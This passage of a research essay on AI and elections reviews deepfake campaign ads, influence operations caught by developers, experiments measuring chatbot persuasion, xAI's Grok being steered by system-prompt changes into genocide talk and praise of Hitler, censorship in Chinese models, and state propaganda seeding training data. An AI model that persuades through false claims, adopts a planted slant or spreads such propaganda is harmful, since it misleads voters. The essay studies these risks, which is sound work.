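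More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Those losses are weak evidence too, because the candidates might have lost by more without the ads, or used them mainly in races they already expected to lose. In the Texas Senate race, an ad supporting Ken Paxton depicted his Republican rival, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and Paxton won the primary. His side then ran several deepfakes of Talarico, and Talarico won the general election. Judging the ads by who won would mean concluding that they worked in the primary and failed in the general election.

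A party could properly test whether an AI ad affects votes by showing it in randomly chosen areas, an ordinary ad in others and no ad in the rest, and then comparing the results.

The people who predicted a flood of deepfakes were about two years early and partly wrong about the source. Many expected it to come from foreign agents and anonymous trolls, but much of it came from American campaigns and political committees.

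### Campaigns that AI developers caught

In September 2024, American intelligence agencies said that AI was helping to improve and speed up foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to write news stories. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operatives had invented seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the writing was convincing enough that legitimate outlets published it.

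This is a problem for one of Simon and Altay's arguments. They say that AI can improve the quality of a lie but can hardly make its source more trustworthy, and that people care more about the source. The Iranians got around this by exploiting the trust that readers already had in their local news site. But a hundred stories in small outlets may have had very few readers, and we can't tell from the number of stories how many people believed them.

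Reports like OpenAI's are also biased, because a developer can see what people do with its own chatbot but not what they do with an open model on their own computers. The operations it catches are probably clumsier than the ones it misses. So if most reported operations reached few people, that is some evidence that AI doesn't help propagandists much, but weaker evidence than it seems.

### Do hidden campaigns escape the count?

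The obvious objection to the record of 2024 is that a good influence operation goes undetected. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly says that the consequences of generative AI are hard to trace because people build it into already complicated processes. Sam Stockwell, who led the Turing Institute's work, said the lack of evidence that AI had changed an election result was reassuring but that there could be "no complacency" (National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns*).

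We can compare lists to partly test whether many cases were missed. Suppose 60 of the German Marshall Fund's 133 cases were also in WIRED's database. WIRED would have caught about 45% of the cases on the other list. If it caught the same share of all cases, its 78 would imply a total of about 173. The true number would probably be higher, since cases that never became public would be missing from both lists. But if two teams working separately keep finding the same cases, it is hard to believe there are thousands more.

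If someone answers every low count of known cases by saying that the rest are hidden, their claim can't be tested. Secrecy also limits a propagandist's reach, because a campaign that reaches millions of people is more likely to be noticed.

### Were the models of 2024 too weak?

Another reply is that AI has improved enormously since 2024. It has, but people have made the same argument before. Kapoor and Narayanan list similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019, Meta's Llama model in 2023 and AI photo editing on phones in 2024. *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (The Fulcrum, 2026) repeated the warning for the midterms and recalled that 2024 was "supposed to be" the first AI election.

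Tests before the midterms showed that chatbots would still help to make fakes. Several produced realistic photos of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox, according to The Atlantic, as quoted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026). When Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested chatbots, the bots consistently argued against election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognise AI images, even ones they had made themselves. These findings concern the supply of fakes, and a sceptic can answer that a lack of supply was never the obstacle to influencing elections.

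The most ambitious forecast is a 2026 paper in Science that warns of "AI swarms", large groups of AI-run accounts that coordinate with each other, pose as ordinary people and make an opinion look more popular than it is. If that happened, the demand argument would be somewhat weaker, because a swarm can influence people who only want to know what their neighbours think, even if they aren't looking for lies and the swarm posts nothing false.

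Counts of deepfakes can't test this forecast, because they measure fake pictures rather than fake people. The bot farms of 2024 are a closer precedent, and they had no measurable effect. Testing the forecast would require social media companies to let researchers check how many accounts discussing an election belong to real people. Its supporters should also say in advance what share of accounts they expect to be fake, and by when, so that they can't move the date after each election in which it doesn't come true.

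### Were deepfakes the wrong thing to watch?

A third reply is that the warnings about deepfakes failed, but the danger was somewhere else. One possible danger is the "liar's dividend", where people dismiss real evidence as AI-made. In 2024, for example, a claim that photos of a crowd at a Kamala Harris event were fake went viral, although thousands of people had been there (Atlantic Council, 2024). Warnings about deepfakes may have made such claims easier to believe. If so, the people who gave the warnings share some of the blame.

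Chatbots may also influence elections, since voters now ask them about candidates. In a survey of American voters by a foundation for political consultants, one in five planned to use AI to research a race, and about twice as many had already got election details from an AI search summary. Only 1% called AI their most credible source. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports these figures and the rise of consultants who advise candidates on how to change what chatbots say about them. Consultants sell many services that don't work, so their rise shows only that campaigns think chatbots' answers matter.

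This may turn out to be the more serious problem, but that would not make Jourová right about deepfakes. This reply is also the easiest to test. Researchers can ask several chatbots the same questions about hundreds of candidates and check the answers against voting records and official election information. A test in February 2024 found that five AI models often gave inaccurate or misleading answers about the American election, while a study of the British election that July had somewhat better results. Testing whether wrong answers change votes is harder, because researchers would need to randomly assign some voters to use a chatbot and then follow them to election day.

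## How well do AI systems persuade people in experiments?

Chatbots can change people's opinions. In the largest experiments, one conversation of about ten minutes moved people's views on a political issue by roughly 9 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, and AI did better than champion debaters at the same task. But researchers paid the participants, and most of the change disappeared within months. The results also don't show how many voters a chatbot would win over in a real election.

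### How the experiments work

Most of these studies have the same design. Researchers ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. They randomly assign some participants to talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement. The rest talk with a chatbot about something unrelated or have no conversation. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the two groups.

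Suppose both groups start at an average of 45. The people who heard the arguments end at 56, and the others at 47. The effect is 9 percentage points rather than 11, because the second group moved 2 points without hearing any arguments. Random assignment matters because people who choose to discuss immigration with a chatbot may already have doubts about it.

An effect of 9 points is an average change, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Everyone may have moved by 9 points, so that a person who started at 20 is now at 29 and still disagrees. Or a few people may have moved a long way while the rest didn't move.

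### What makes a chatbot more persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports 76,977 responses from British adults. In each conversation, one of 19 language models argued for one of 707 political positions. The average effect was 9.4 points.

In British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking with an AI persuaded people more than reading a message it had written. Reading a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and talking with GPT-4.5 moved them by 3.6 points more, according to the version of the paper prepared for the journal *Science*. In the United States, though, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments were much larger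 than most, so I trust them more on a difference of 3 or 4 points, but the advantage of conversation may depend on the topic and the model.

When Hackenburg and colleagues gave AI models information about the person they were talking to, persuasion rose by only 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method of personalisation they tested added more than 1 point. So people who dismissed the common fear that AI will study each voter and find the words that work on them were mostly right, at least about the models of 2025.

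Model size mattered somewhat more. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. Developers' work after that main stage of training can matter even more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size and released less than eight months apart, differed by 3.5 points. OpenAI's methods aren't public, so outsiders can't say exactly what caused the difference.

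The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. Models told only to "Be as persuasive as you can" moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some techniques that sound more sophisticated, such as appealing to the person's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

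This result matters for the dispute over open models because a propagandist could run a model that small on his own computer. He would still need data to train the second model, which is much harder to get than the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how far people's opinions moved.

### The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy

The most persuasive chatbots made many factual claims. Across the different instructions given to chatbots, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

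About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer version was also more persuasive than the older one and made considerably more false claims. An AI program with web search checked the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

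Lies do not appear to persuade better than the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information. It made more false claims than a model given the ordinary instruction to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model told to use facts probably makes false claims because it has to produce 25 claims in ten minutes and keeps going after it runs out of good ones.

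Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation they tested.

People are bad at noticing when a conversation partner makes false claims. In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Their answers were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

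This casts some doubt on Vance's trust in people to judge information for themselves. His supporters could reply that the participants had only a few minutes and little reason to look anything up, whereas a voter who cares about an issue can check a claim later. That is true, but people have no reason to check a claim they don't suspect.

### Three elections and a ballot measure

Most people have thought less about railway policy than about who should be president, so policy opinions may be easier to move than votes. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election.

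In one study, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study, reports that the chatbots shifted preferences between the two candidates by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the shift remained a month later. By comparison, it estimates that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point.

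Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the chatbot that supported her (95% interval 1.2 to 3.1), according to the study's supplement. The share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with the chatbot that supported him (0.6 to 2.3).

The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. In Canada, the share choosing the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, rose by 7.2 percentage points after people talked with a chatbot that supported him, but by 2.5 points when the chatbot was told to avoid facts and evidence. In Poland, people who talked with the chatbot supporting Rafał Trzaskowski were 9.5 points more likely to choose him than people who talked with his rival's chatbot, though the interval ran from 4.5 to 14.4.

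The Polish figure compares a chatbot arguing for Trzaskowski with one arguing for his rival, so it includes both the support he gained from the first and the support he lost because of the second. A campaign whose opponent had no chatbot should expect a smaller gain.

Lin and colleagues found the largest effects, in double digits, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. This fits the idea that people are easiest to persuade on subjects they haven't thought much about. Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, and most had probably made up their minds about him. If so, chatbots are a bigger danger in referendums and local elections than in the presidential races that most warnings were about.

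In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones. Lin and colleagues also used AI to check the claims, which a conservative might distrust, though they tested whether its ratings were reliable. If the finding is right, a voter who asks for the case for a conservative candidate gets a less accurate answer than one who asks for the case against. Andreessen and Vance complained about this sort of slant, although it may have come from the models' training text rather than from anybody's decision.

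### AI against champion debaters

These results leave open what AI adds to human persuasion, the question LeCun raised with his joke about babies. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues come close to answering it. They compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was a person or a machine.

The human persuaders had serious advantages. Some were the top performers in a tournament where 1,154 people competed to change strangers' minds. Others were 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In a later round, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see how it would have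 replied at any point in their old conversations.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points (95% interval) | AI's lead over them, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
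| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the different groups of human persuaders.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

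A sceptic can fairly say that the AI won by typing fast, and that the rules made the contest harder for people, who couldn't paste in prepared text as a real campaigner would. People might also do better in speech, where nobody has to type, but the experiments didn't test that.

Even so, the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as the best group of humans, and champion debaters are scarce. A campaign that wanted to hold 100,000 conversations of 14 minutes each would need all 56 debaters to work full-time for about ten weeks. The best answer to LeCun's joke is that AI could hold many of those conversations at once.

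The UK AI Security Institute supported these experiments, and they didn't come from a company with a chatbot to sell, so Techdirt's complaint about AI companies hyping their own products doesn't apply. The institute's support also shows that it kept studying persuasion after it changed its name.

### The donation test

Hackenburg and colleagues also ran a test with real money, because people can rate a statement without giving anything up. People talked either with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had collected more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Each person then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity.

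People who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6p more than people who had talked about something unrelated. Those who had talked with the AI gave 21.3p more. The paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective, but the multiple is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p difference between the two is more reliable, with an interval of 11.3p to 18.1p.

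This makes it hard to argue that people only told the researchers what they wanted to hear. Still, giving away part of a pound you have just been handed is much easier than setting up a monthly payment. The canvassers' previous success may also have depended on talking to people in person. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

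### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Persuasion by a chatbot can also do people good. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's reasons with evidence. Their belief in it fell by about 20%. The reduction lasted at least two months and occurred even among people with deeply held beliefs, according to the description the researchers published with their data. Belief in conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed with the chatbot fell too.

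A 20% fall in belief would take someone from 80% sure that the moon landings were faked to 64% sure. Most participants therefore still believed the theory afterwards, as Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* points out. It quotes the psychologist Robbie Sutton, who welcomed the study but thinks the needs that draw people to conspiracy theories remain. He compared the theories to junk food because they don't satisfy those needs.

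The finding has held up in later work. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, varied the conversations in eight ways, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the finding to centuries-old beliefs. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), a related study of American opinion on immigration and the war in Ukraine, found that conversations with AI reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points in one experiment, and that the effect lasted a month.

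Anyone who wants to make chatbots less persuasive should take the loss of these benefits into account. But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a 2026 study, again led by Costello, in which language models persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories. A chatbot that can talk someone out of believing the moon landings were faked can probably also talk someone into it, so its effect depends a lot on who writes its instructions.

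### How long the effects last

In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month, close to the third that remained in the American election study.

Most of the persuasive effect had faded by the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people from the debater and canvasser experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

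They argue that people who were just trying to please the researchers wouldn't still hold the new opinion months later. I think this works for the 14% that lasted, but some of the other 86% could still have been politeness, or a passing impression that never became an opinion. A wish to please wouldn't easily explain why AI beat the humans, though, because people had as much reason to be polite to a human debater.

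How much the fading matters depends on the persuader's goal. An effect that lasts ten days is long enough for a campaign, which could hold its conversations in the last week before the vote. A government trying to improve its image abroad would have to keep having them. Nobody has yet shown whether the effects of weekly conversations with a persuasive chatbot would add up, or whether people would get bored and stop listening.

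### Why a campaign might do worse than an experiment

The participants had agreed to a paid conversation. In the 2025 British experiments, they could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, which suggests that many found it interesting. However, these were people who sign up for online surveys, and someone who gets a text message from a campaign while cooking dinner will probably delete it.

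Human persuasion appears much weaker in real campaigns than in paid surveys, so we should expect AI persuasion to shrink as well. Professional canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points in the 2026 experiments, but in the field experiments that Simon and Altay cite, general-election campaigning had no average effect on which candidate people chose. The comparison isn't exact, because the canvassers were arguing about policies rather than candidates.

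People may also become suspicious of AI, which seems to make it less persuasive when they suspect political bias. In the American election study, the AI persuaded people even though they already knew it would try to, according to Nature Asia (2025). Hackenburg and colleagues likewise cite research in which labelling a message as AI-written didn't make it less persuasive. But in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people had been led to see it as politically biased. Accusing chatbots of being woke or right-wing may therefore make them a little less influential.

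A campaign's opponents can use chatbots too. In the American study, the gains for Harris and Trump were similar enough that the difference could be due to chance. If both campaigns reached the same voters with equally good chatbots, the effects might mostly cancel out, as they often do with advertising. They wouldn't if one side had a much better model or far more money. Competition between campaigns also wouldn't prevent steering by a model's owner, because the company could decide which positions its model argues for well, and both campaigns might be renting that model.

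### How many votes could it move?

A simple calculation shows what the experiments leave open. The number of votes moved is roughly:

votes moved = voters × share reached × share of those who switch × share of switches that last until election day

As a made-up example, suppose a campaign gets 2% of 5,000,000 voters to talk with its chatbot. If 3% of those people switch their vote and half of the switches last, the campaign changes 1,500 votes. If it reaches 20% of voters instead, it changes 15,000.

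A switch rate of 3% is somewhat higher than Lin and colleagues found in the United States and lower than they found in Canada. Half is a high estimate of how many switches would last if the conversations take place long before the vote. If only 14% lasted, as in the longest follow-up of opinions, the campaign would change 420 votes with the smaller audience and 4,200 with the larger one.

Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes. So moving 1,500 votes could change the margin by up to 3,000, or 0.06 percentage points, which would decide only an extremely close election. Moving 15,000 could change it by up to 0.6 points, and elections that close are fairly common.

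Both camps can therefore cite the American experiment accurately. A sceptic will say that even with people's full attention, a chatbot gained only about 2 points, most of which was gone a month later, and that a campaign would be lucky to get 2% of voters to reply. A worried person will say that the chatbot did better than the adverts campaigns spend fortunes on, and that it can talk to millions of people. They agree on the results but disagree about what share of voters a chatbot would reach, which the experiment didn't measure.

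Sceptics have the better evidence on reach so far. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose results alarm many people, acknowledge that the long conversations in their experiments would be hard to reproduce elsewhere, and they cite research suggesting that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness. But they also note that American campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, that some reportedly use AI to reply to voters, and that hundreds of millions of people already talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Those chatbots reach far more people than a campaign could, but they aren't normally instructed to persuade anyone.

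An accelerationist can't easily argue that AI's reach among voters will stay low. If Andreessen is right that everyone will have an AI mentor, nearly all voters will regularly have long conversations with an AI, and even a very small effect per conversation could decide elections if the companies behind these AIs chose to use it.

Campaigns that use chatbots could settle much of the disagreement about their reach by counting and publishing how many voters they contacted, how many replied, and how many were still talking after ten minutes. Both a sceptic who expects a reach of 2% and a pessimist who expects 20% should want to see those numbers.

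## Can AI shape public discussion without a persuasion campaign?

AI can shape public discussion without a persuasion campaign, at least on a small scale. In experiments, people who asked a slanted chatbot ordinary questions moved towards its slant. Companies and governments have already changed chatbots' answers. Nobody has yet measured the effect on a whole country's debate.

Unlike most chatbots, the ones in the persuasion experiments had instructions to change people's minds. The worry here is that so many people get answers from the same chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week used ChatGPT in spring 2025.

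Suppose 1,000 people in a town ask their brothers-in-law about a proposed tax. Some exaggerate its benefits and others its costs, so the errors partly cancel out. If all 1,000 people instead ask the same chatbot and it leaves out the main cost, they all make the same mistake. This can happen even if the chatbot is not good at persuasion, and whether or not anyone slanted it on purpose.

### Grok in May and July 2025

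The clearest cases of people inside an AI company steering its chatbot involve Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI and replies publicly to users on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. One began when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). SpaceDaily reported that when a user asked why, Grok answered that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had accused the country's leaders of pushing for such a genocide.

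Chatbots' accounts of their own instructions are unreliable, but xAI's explanation largely agreed with Grok's. The company said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and monitor it around the clock. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that the company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

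Over the 4 July weekend, xAI updated Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction that day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

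xAI's apology, quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), blamed a code update that had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. The company said the underlying language model wasn't at fault. In The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, the cause is an "outdated" instruction that had slipped into the prompt. That's an odd description if it means the line about political incorrectness, which xAI had published only days earlier.

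On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. He found it "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a left-wing Grok and MechaHitler (Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025)). The owner of a major chatbot was personally adjusting its politics, which supports people who worry about owner steering, although his lack of success also supports those who think such steering is harder than it sounds.

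Users noticed both changes within hours, as sceptics can fairly point out, but they noticed the first because Grok was talking about genocide to a baseball podcast. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa and asked for a slightly different emphasis, each user would have seen one plausible answer. We shouldn't assume that such instructions exist just because they would be hard to spot. Outsiders could look for them by asking Grok the same few hundred political questions every week and checking for sudden changes in its answers.

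Neither incident tells us whether Grok changed anybody's mind. A chatbot that calls itself MechaHitler probably wins over very few people.

### What Chinese models leave out

In China, the state sets the limits on what generative AI can say. Rules issued in 2023 require it to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before they release a chatbot that could influence public opinion.

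In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. Among the Chinese models, when asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. OpenAI's GPT-4o never refused.

False answers are harder for users to notice than refusals, which at least show that something is missing. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

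Pan and Xu tested whether the Chinese models refused more often because they had learned from censored text or because they were worse at answering questions. If censored Chinese text were the whole cause, each model should have refused far more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. If the Chinese models were just worse, they should also have done badly on 30 less sensitive questions, but the gap mostly closed on those. Pan and Xu caution that they haven't proved that regulation caused the refusals. I think regulation is the most likely explanation, since the rules require roughly what the models do.

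### Propaganda in the training data

A government can also influence models it doesn't regulate, because developers train them on text from the web. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked official sites would miss most of them.

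To test whether scripted articles affect a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained an open model, Llama 2, on 6,400 of them. Almost 80% of the time, its answers in Chinese were then more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect, so the shift was not just a result of training on more Chinese.

They then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers, translated into one language, without knowing which language each was originally in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, but only about half the time when the questions weren't about China. Across 37 other countries, models also tended to give more favourable answers about a government in its own language where the press was less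 free, though that is only a correlation.

Messing, one of the researchers, has since tested models newer than GPT-3.5 and found that they complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates. The propaganda is evidently still in the training data, but better recall of its phrases doesn't mean the slant has grown.

Waight and colleagues believe this influence has so far been unintentional. Chinese officials wrote the articles for newspaper readers, and the articles later ended up in the models' training data. Governments now have a reason to write text specifically to influence the models, and small languages seem especially vulnerable. State media makes up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

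Some developers already treat deliberate seeding of the web as a threat. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filter Russian-language text because the Russian state spreads propaganda across the web in dozens of languages, and because Russian law suppresses opposing views on some topics. They believe they are the first to do this when training a language model. The precaution is reasonable, but it doesn't show how often models repeat material planted for them. The evidence for accidental influence is much better. Filtering also raises Andreessen's question of whose values a model should have, because somebody has to decide what counts as propaganda.

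### What a slanted chatbot does to its users

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested what happens when people unknowingly use a slanted chatbot. They randomly assigned 299 American Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Each person had to send the chatbot three to twenty messages per task.

In the first task, people learned about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. They mostly used the chatbot as a search engine. About 81% of first messages asked what the topic was, and only about 6% of people wanted the chatbot's opinion. Even so, Democrats who used the conservative version became more favourable to the conservative topics than those who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal version became less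 favourable to them.

In the second task, people played a mayor dividing money between four services, and could change their budget after discussing it with the chatbot. These were some of the largest changes:

| Participants and chatbot | Service | Change in share of the budget, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) |
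| Democrats, conservative chatbot | Veterans | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | Education | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | Public safety | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |

The conservative chatbot didn't make Republicans noticeably keener on conservative topics, perhaps because they were already keen. People who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as people who didn't. Those who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less.

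The experiment has limits. Fisher and colleagues chose topics that few people had opinions about, gave the chatbots a strong slant, and asked for people's views straight afterwards. Most of the effect of deliberate persuasion fades within months, and this effect may fade too. But people come back to the same chatbot with new questions, so a steady slant has more chances to influence them than a single conversation does.

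### Newspapers, search engines and rival chatbots

Newspapers and search engines also influence people. Fisher and colleagues cite research showing that slanted newspapers and television affect people's decisions, and *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) cites evidence that search suggestions can have manipulative effects. So it is an exaggeration to call AI influence unprecedented. But this is a poor reason to dismiss it, because slanted news is a real problem that many accelerationists constantly complain about.

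The number of independent sources people have matters more. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people and judged how positive the descriptions were. Models from different parts of the world had different leanings, and so did models from different American companies. This supports the sceptics' case, because if one company slants its chatbot, its rivals probably won't all slant theirs the same way.

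Users can also switch chatbots unless their government blocks the alternatives, as China began doing with ChatGPT in February 2023. People who can choose may pick a chatbot that agrees with them. In an experiment reported in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people could choose a left-leaning or right-leaning chatbot to help them check headlines. The left-leaning one was chosen by 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates, and the right-leaning one by 64.2% of conservatives. This competition stops any one company from misleading everybody, but it doesn't make people better informed.

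A single chatbot may also adapt to each user. *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a study of Brazilian politics, describes the result as "personalized echo chambers". This complicates the argument about a common source, because if a chatbot tells left-wing and right-wing users different things, it isn't giving them all the same mistake. People who worry about chatbots should say whether they expect chatbots to make everyone think alike or to confirm what each person already thinks, and on which subjects. A chatbot could do both, for example by agreeing with each user's opinion of the president while giving them all the same wrong figure for the national debt.

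### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In the cases so far, somebody deliberately slanted the chatbot or the text it learned from. AI could also change public discussion without anyone intending it, and research on this second possibility began with software that finishes people's sentences.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side as they typed. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to share its opinion in a survey afterwards. The survey result matters more, because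 someone in a hurry might accept a suggested sentence she doesn't believe.

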